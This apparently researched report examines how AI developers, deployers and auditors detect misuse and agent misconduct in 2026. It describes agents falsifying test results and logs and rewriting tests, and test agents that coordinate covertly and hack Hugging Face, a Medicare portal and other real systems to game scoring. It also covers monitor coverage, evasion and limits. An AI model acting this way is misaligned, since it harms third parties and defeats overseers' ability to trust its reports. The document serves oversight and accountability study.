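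The provider can check the account before it examines the text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company can require customers to verify their identity if it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve. Classifiers then score the text for particular kinds of misuse, such as weapons development, and can block it. If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses. The provider then stores a record of the exchange unless it has agreed not to. Google says it also uses classifiers and protections inside the model for Gemini, and disables malicious accounts.

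Human investigators usually get involved later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners, and public information. The investigators review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts.

### Evidence that builds up

A single request is sometimes enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application named a military research institute, and investigators traced the application to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it.

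Most requests are less revealing. Anthropic also banned a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who was buying goods with military uses through intermediaries in other countries. Each request was for a quotation, a tender document or a list of suppliers, which any purchasing department might ask for.

In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that claimed to have only human users. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. The studio's standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

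The history of an account helps because weak evidence accumulates. By Bayes' theorem, after $n$ requests the odds that an account is engaged in misuse are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n,$$

where $r_i$ is how many times likelier request $i$ is to come from a misuser than from an innocent customer, given the earlier requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 10,000 is engaged in misuse and that every $r_i$ is 2. After one request, the probability of misuse is about 1 in 5,000. After ten it is 9%, and after twenty it is 99%. If the operator spreads the twenty requests over ten accounts and the provider doesn't connect them, the probability for each account is only about 1 in 2,500.

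Requests that share an innocent cause add little evidence of misuse, just as repeated readings of one chip add little to the first. A security engineer hired by a bank to test its defences may ask twenty questions about breaking into networks, all for that job. A system that doubles its estimated odds of criminal intent with each question will wrongly conclude that the engineer is almost certainly a criminal.

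### Many accounts, one operator

According to Anthropic, a person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. The known output includes at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, which averages three or four per account. An analyst examining only one account would have seen little of the operation. Anthropic has shared indicators of the operation with other companies, including the batch format.

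Comparing accounts is even more important for detecting unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. Anthropic attributes several such campaigns to Chinese developers. Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts gives very different pictures:

| Developer, according to Anthropic | Period | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
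|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like an occasional user, while one that sends 860 might attract attention by itself, though a busy business could send as many. To find a network of accounts, Anthropic looks for irregularities in metadata, such as internet addresses that new accounts share with banned ones. It then tries to attribute the network to an organisation, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

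Outsiders can't check most of these attributions because the evidence is in the provider's private logs, and the provider competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort to extract its models' protected reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI linked parts of that effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

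One account can also carry the traffic of several people. Anthropic found an account that relayed tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them was writing a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. When someone steals a company's API key, their requests are mixed with the company's legitimate traffic. One hacktivist campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. In both cases, the account's history combines innocent and harmful use, so a ban may affect people who did nothing wrong.

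### What the providers found in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It seldom dates both the start of an operation and the ban, so the time to detection is usually known only within limits:

| Operation | Lead or signal | Accounts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | 1 | Not given |
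| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Investigation of influence operations in the region; sites had published near-identical articles within three minutes | 1 | Articles appeared on 11 September 2025; ban came at least 11 weeks later |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 | Not given |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Internal investigation into weapons work | 9, of which 8 did only ordinary freelance work | Work began in mid-May 2026; ban came within about three and a half months |
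| Surveillance tools for Iranian security agencies | Not given | 16 | Not given |

Users sometimes supply the decisive evidence themselves. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location from Anthropic's systems but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

OpenAI's investigators use a similar mix of signals. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts. It doesn't say how many accounts each group contained or how long detection took. The operators wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for comments in English, some in the voice of ordinary Americans. Many translators and marketing agencies work the same way, so these signals don't prove misuse. Stronger evidence came from internal work reports that operators had uploaded to ChatGPT and from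 suspicious accounts on X that had posted the generated text.

Several of OpenAI's other cases depended on information from outside its logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a scam network in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a fake think tank with copied academic work on its website. The distillation campaign is one of the few cases with dates. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, and it announced the disruption on 30 September, so detection took less than three months.

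Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines Gemini traffic with the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business. Google says it has identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown software flaw) that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

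The published cases are not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. In its September report, Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable and novel. People who hide their intentions well are less likely to appear in either set, so conclusions about how attackers use AI apply mainly to those the provider caught and understood.

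### Classifier errors and innocent professionals

Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's June report gives error rates for the companies' deployed classifiers, so readers can't calculate how much misuse the classifiers miss or how many innocent customers they flag.

Anthropic's report gives a few partial figures. In one Iranian malware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. This figure covers the model's refusals in a single case, so it can't be used as a classifier's detection rate. Protection also varied between Claude models. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models for several weeks because the classifiers on its stronger ones would have blocked the work.

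Even a search limited to institutions of particular concern can turn up mostly innocent leads. Anthropic looked for state-backed biological research in 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Harmless and harmful work often require the same knowledge. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to identify a gene that helps the virus evade the immune system, and to confirm that deleting it makes the virus less dangerous. The result could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen one. Anthropic's classifier let the request through because the request focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer intent in such fields, and so can't allow all the beneficial work while preventing all the harm.

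Security work presents the same difficulty. One criminal whom Anthropic investigated claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. In marketing, the operator of the Kenyan political campaign used the same template to advertise retail brands. A provider would need to know who had agreed to what, and who was hiding their identity, to tell the paid reward from the extortion or the advertisement from the propaganda.

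### Misuse, misalignment and missing outcomes

In many of these cases the model did what its user asked. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on the country's three mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. The record of this work reveals a great deal about the consultant and the probable client, Mali's state intelligence service, but gives no reason to suspect that Claude was pursuing an aim of its own.

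A provider can still learn about alignment from misuse records, because developers intend their models to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, for example, prohibits surveillance without consent. Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to people who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character. A dishonest customer had created the situation, but Claude's behavior still departed from what Anthropic wanted.

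Misaligned conduct towards an honest customer is harder to find in the traffic. If a coding agent reports that a program works, the provider can store the statement but may have no copy of the system the program has to run on. If the financial assistant recommends a fund, the provider doesn't learn whether the advice suited the client. When the assistant requests a transfer, the provider may see the request but not the client's consent, which could be a signature in the firm's files. These exchanges contain nothing that a classifier for fraud or weapons is built to detect.

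Sometimes a provider learns the outcome because the user returns. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and came back within hours to ask what had gone wrong. In other cases the provider has only the user's account of success. The operators of a Malaysian election platform had a dashboard that showed millions of artificial views, a figure Anthropic couldn't verify. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation whose members used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly did not see them use its models to create campaign material, and they had reason to exaggerate their results to a superior.

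### Traffic that a provider can't see

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and replies. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service. The provider can still check single requests, because a classifier can score text without anyone storing it. In fact, the platform's developers described their academic customers as sensitive to blocks by Anthropic's classifiers. But the provider loses the history it would need to combine weak evidence or compare accounts.

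Resale also separates the provider from the people who use its model. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model signs its own contracts with customers, and the developer depends on that company to identify them and investigate complaints. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

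Many operations also divide their work among providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. The chikungunya platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could record that it had blocked a request, but the answer would be in the competitor's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Providers can partly connect these records by sharing tips, such as the one OpenAI gave Anthropic about Kenya.

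A model that runs on the user's own machines creates no API traffic. The finished surveillance system in Mali uses a local model, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to engineering help but left the system running. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern AI use after training and found none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Many of the tools are already commercially available, but they work well only if the deployer cooperates and the user has limited skill.

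### Privacy and aggregate analysis

There are good reasons to limit what providers can see. Prompts contain medical worries, legal problems and trade secrets, and storing them also creates a target for thieves and governments. Anthropic's report unintentionally provides an example. It accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, and says those requests contained passwords for a Russian government database, a company's plans for its main AI programme, and footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Those customers had never chosen to deal with Anthropic, but its investigators could read the requests because they had passed through Anthropic's systems.

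Ansari points out that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. False alarms further reduce privacy, because an investigator may read an innocent person's messages to rule out wrongdoing.

Anthropic argues that for advanced biology, providers need to retain some data and check customers and their institutions, and that the most capable models should be available only through programmes for trusted users. This argument is strongest for dual-use work that reaches the provider through an unknown intermediary. It is weaker for a hospital or law firm whose identity the provider has confirmed, because the risk of misuse is lower and the records are especially sensitive.

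Providers can answer some questions without identifying users. For example, they can measure rates of misbehaviour in de-identified conversations, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT, to see whether a new model deceives users more often than the last one.

A provider could apply the same approach to misuse. Software would assign each conversation to a category, and analysts would see totals only for categories with some minimum number of accounts. The minimum protects individuals, because a category with one account might describe a recognisable person, but it also hides small operations. With a minimum of 1,000 accounts, the totals might reveal a distillation network of 5,000 but not the 29 accounts that produced fake news in Bangladesh, or the single account that built the interception system in Mali. To find those, someone must be able to trace a suspicious pattern back to the accounts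 behind it. Everyone else's privacy then depends on who can do this and what evidence they need first.

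## Applications: actions, consequences and incidents

The deployer's records often contain the outcomes missing from a provider's logs, because the deployer's software carries out what the model requests. The financial firm has the client's instruction, the limits it set on the transaction tool, the record of the transfer and any later complaint. It can use these to compare what the assistant did with what the people involved wanted.

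That comparison depends partly on permissions. A transfer of $4,000 is routine if the firm lets the assistant move up to $5,000 by itself, and a breach if the assistant had to ask the client first. The provider knows the limit only if the firm wrote it into the standing instructions.

### A false report of a passed test

Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its invoicing program and check that the program still passes all 200 tests. The agent replies that every test passed, but the program fails three of them.

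An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, read a file or send a message. The company's software carries out each request and can log its content, time and result. For a test run, the result includes an exit code, a number that is zero only if the program passed every test in that run. The company also has a version history, which lists every change to the program and its tests, and it can run the original tests again without the agent. The record that exposes the false report depends on what the agent did:

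| What the agent did | Tool-call log | Version history | New run of the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran the tests | No test command | Only the intended change | Three failures |
| Ran them and misreported the result | Exit code other than zero | Only the intended change | Three failures |
| Ran only some of them | Exit code of zero for a partial run | Only the intended change | Three failures |
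| Rewrote the three tests so that the program would pass | Exit code of zero | Edits to the tests | Three failures |

A manager who looked only for an exit code of zero would accept the false report in the last two cases. A new run catches all four, but it shows only that the program is faulty. To judge whether the agent deceived anyone, the company has to compare the agent's statement with the information the agent had at the time. If the agent received a failing result and reported a pass, the report contradicted the agent's own inputs. If the company's software had cut off the end of a long output before the agent received it, the false report may have been a mistake.

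These comparisons work only if the agent can't alter the log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents and found that roughly 7% contained falsified passages, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the falsification METR saw was small-scale, but it is a good reason to keep at least one record on a system the agent can't write to, such as the server that runs the tests.

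### What the deployer lacks

The deployer normally has no access to the model's weights, so it can't build a probe or retrain the model to see whether it was deliberately underperforming. It doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and often receives only a summary of the model's written reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of misbehaving agents to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards. A deployer can describe the conditions and its own safeguards, but depends on the provider for much of the rest.

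Products with several suppliers are even harder to investigate. Neumann and Singh describe a mental health chatbot that a company offers its employees. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside company's classifier labels the case a crisis, a language model writes a response, and a formal report is filed. Each component may have worked as its maker intended. The employer can see that a passing complaint became a high-priority case, but not how the classifier arrived at its label. Testing the language model alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

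A deployer also sees only its own customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model mishandles one session in 20,000. A firm with 1,000 sessions a month would have a chance of

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{12{,}000} \approx 0.55$$

of seeing no such case in a year. If it did see one, it would struggle to tell a rare fault in the model from a fault in its own software. A provider with ten million sessions a month would handle about 500 of these cases, but few would stand out because it wouldn't know how they had ended. To find the fault, the provider would need reports of outcomes from many deployers, which it could match with its own logs.

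### What became public about agents at work

Most of what the public learned in 2026 about misconduct by agents came from developers' own reports or press coverage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, is broader because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results, as in the test example, and some tried to hide what they had done. Calculating a rate of misconduct would also require the number of tasks the agents attempted.

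A smaller case shows that evidence can be spread among people who have never dealt with one another. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes (ASD, 2026). The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A log that recorded only whether the assistant had completed its task would show a success. The harm would appear in the gym's system, and the customer who lost a place might never learn why.

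### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

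OpenAI had the earliest warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in May. Around the end of that month, an internal team noticed the messages, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity that responders traced to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and applied fixes, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the messages or understand their importance.

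Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that the AI system it uses to pick out real threats from its security logs flagged the intrusion. Its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to law enforcement. They could tell that autonomous agents had carried it out, but not whose model the agents used. The commercial models they first tried blocked their requests, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

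On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, an alarm about separate activity inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation, in which staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server and the account on that outside service in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also say OpenAI discovered its agents' role well after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

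Hugging Face could determine from its logs which systems the agents entered and what they took. OpenAI's transcripts also contained the agents' reasoning, and METR learned from it that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. That finding is the most directly relevant to alignment, and nobody could have made it from Hugging Face's logs.

METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes mainly from the company. Much of that account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible than an ordinary self-report.

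### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned of the breach from OpenAI nearly twelve weeks after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it got into a Services Australia statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

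OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Services Australia 29 days after that, in an email sent at 2.42 am on 10 September to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it on 23 September, and OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

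The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and was poorly prepared to recognise a novel incident of this kind. It says that developers have the greatest visibility of their models' behaviour.

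What the agent did is still in dispute. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived versions of the site's code directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login, so the agent may have been following the site's directions. In its email to the agency, OpenAI described further actions, including reading parts of internal program files and creating a small test file on the server. The agent's activity log should settle much of the dispute, but as of late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released it. Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's statement that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

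### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments run with an outside partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

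Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and in five of the six runs the model had written that its target was real. The company acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. PyPI, a public registry of Python software, did automatically remove a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, but only after the package had been available for about an hour and had run on 15 systems.

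In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the scan was thorough, because Anthropic already knew about them and a scan that caught each such incident half the time would still find all four in about 6% of cases ($0.5^4$).

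Anthropic also revised its reading of the transcripts. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models discounted evidence that the targets were real and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

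The new reading came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted the models at points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence. Mythos 5 continued its attack when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally ended its attack by itself, which Anthropic treated in July as an encouraging sign, but it continued attacking in most reruns. A deployer with only the original log would have seen the model stop and had no reason to think this was luck. To repeat the experiment, the deployer would need the same version of the model and a way to restart it with its earlier reasoning in place.

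Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack. Both companies had left product safeguards off during the tests to measure what the models could do.

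### Who noticed first

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first, and in which record | When the affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, in its security logs | By 16 July; learned on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of past runs, by 12 August | 11 September |
| Anthropic's first three | April onwards | Anthropic, in test transcripts, on 24 July | 27 July for the two organisations it could reach |
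| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in transcripts its first search had missed, in August | By the September report |

In each case the developer was running its own agents, so it had the tool-call logs, the written reasoning and the weights. In an ordinary deployment, these would be split between the deployer and the provider. The delays came from how the companies read and acted on those records. They had hundreds of millions of transcripts or more, and searched them for this kind of conduct only after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff also read one important alarm on 27 June and decided to let the run continue.

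The training pipeline also contained an early sign. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained during the weeks when agents could leave one another messages and reach the internet. Chip telemetry would have helped little, since it would have shown only that models were running, as OpenAI intended. Monitoring customers' API traffic wouldn't normally cover a developer's internal tests.

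Other cases from the same summer show who else can notice an incident first. On 29 July, OpenAI learned from Irregular that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the UK AI Security Institute discovered unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests. In May, OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki for programmers as a message board. According to The Next Web, two outside researchers uncovered this in late August from more than 15,000 edits to the site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, although employees said they had known about it for weeks.

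Three publicised cases can't establish how often the affected party notices first. That happened in one of the three, if Anthropic's tests count as one case. Even if the cases were a random sample of such incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 91%. They are far from random, because the public hears about an incident only if somebody notices it, and the Hugging Face attack led to the discovery of the others. All three involved unauthorised access to computer systems by internal agents of two companies.

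The cases refute some general assumptions, because one counterexample is enough to do so. They show that a developer can have complete transcripts and several warnings and still learn of an attack after the victim does, and that an affected organisation can go months without noticing an intrusion. The cases offer much less guidance on misconduct that harms no outsider at first. If a coding agent reports a failed test as passed, probably only the people who use its work will notice, and only if they check the result.

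## How evidence held by developers reaches outsiders

Developers control the transcripts of incidents such as the 2026 break-ins, as well as their training records, internal monitoring and tests of unreleased models. They can publish a summary of this evidence, let auditors read it, let outsiders work inside the company, or run an agreed test on hardware that protects both sides' secrets. Employees can also disclose it without permission.

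### What developers publish

A developer can publish a system card without giving up much secrecy, because it decides what goes into the card. Some cards include outsiders' results, such as the UK AISI and Apollo tests of Astra in OpenAI's card, but descriptions of training data tend to be very general. For example, the Claude 4 card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that an inspector would also want to know which model generated each dataset.

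An outright lie in a system card is risky for the company, because an employee or a later investigation may expose it. Leaving out an awkward result or describing it generously is safer, and readers are less likely to notice.

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development. It wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives the values and what outsiders would need to verify them:

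| Measure | Published value | Needed for outside verification |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did none with full autonomy | A common method, and a check on the model that acts as judge |
| Oversight of agents' actions | In August 2026, monitors covered 100% of actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The monitors' detection rate for known misconduct, and independent attempts to evade them |
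| Allocation of computing | From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety took 6% of the computing used for AI research, and 12% of the part that AI led | Definitions of the categories, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample |

The second measure bears most directly on alignment. Coverage of 100% means that a monitor examined every action, but not that it caught every bad one. Let $b$ be the share of actions that deserved blocking, $d$ the monitors' detection rate and $f$ their false-positive rate. Then

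$$d\,b + f\,(1-b) = 0.00002 .$$

If the monitors never blocked an innocent action, the share of actions that should be blocked, $b$, is $0.00002/d$, where $d$ is the share of those actions the monitors catch. The published figure therefore fits a rate of one in 50,000 if the monitors catch all such actions and one in 5,000 if they catch a tenth of them. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, so this tenfold difference could mean many missed actions.

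The computing figures should be easier to verify, since chip use leaves records outside the research team. But they cover a single week, and the safety share depends on which work Anthropic counts as safety research.

### Audit assurance levels

An auditor can compare a company's claims with evidence that the company hasn't published. How much the auditor's approval is worth depends on how much of that evidence the company selected. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell:

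| Level | Basis of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; mainly covers one system | Best existing practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; also covers company-wide risks | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider view of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
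| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level and the subject, auditors might need access to model internals, training processes, records of compute use, governance records and staff. For example, to check Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research, an auditor at the lowest level might read the company's calculation, while one at AAL-2 might also examine the job logs behind it. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to confirm that the logs were complete, perhaps by comparing them with a cloud provider's invoices or signed readings from the chips.

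Auditors can also introduce errors, especially if they hope the company will hire them again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait through a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a company can change its model within days of an audit.

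### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews show what an outside evaluator has been able to obtain so far. In 2025, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, and supplied further evidence in writing and in conversation. When METR reviewed a February 2026 report, it could also use material from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

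Anthropic argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

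METR assessed part of the next risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that review was part of an 11-week METR assessment, with about 15 interviews, of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was restricted, so it depended on Anthropic to supply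 complete data.

The redactions make METR's conclusions much harder to check. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers can't judge whether the redacted evidence would narrow that range. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

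METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, that it left out no redacted information important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would help assess the alignment of training pipelines as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks on behalf of regulators.

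Tests of a finished model come too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example, because its causes arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator might have seen the agents' messages to one another in May. But OpenAI's own staff did notice them and the attack still happened, so evaluators also need someone to act on what they report.

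EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. The arrangement began in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require some redactions.

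Six people can read only a small part of what Anthropic's agents produce. If each read 100 randomly chosen transcripts every working day, they would get through about 12,000 in a month. Suppose they were looking for something as rare as the break-ins in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which occurred in about one run in 23,500. The chance that their sample contained even one would be

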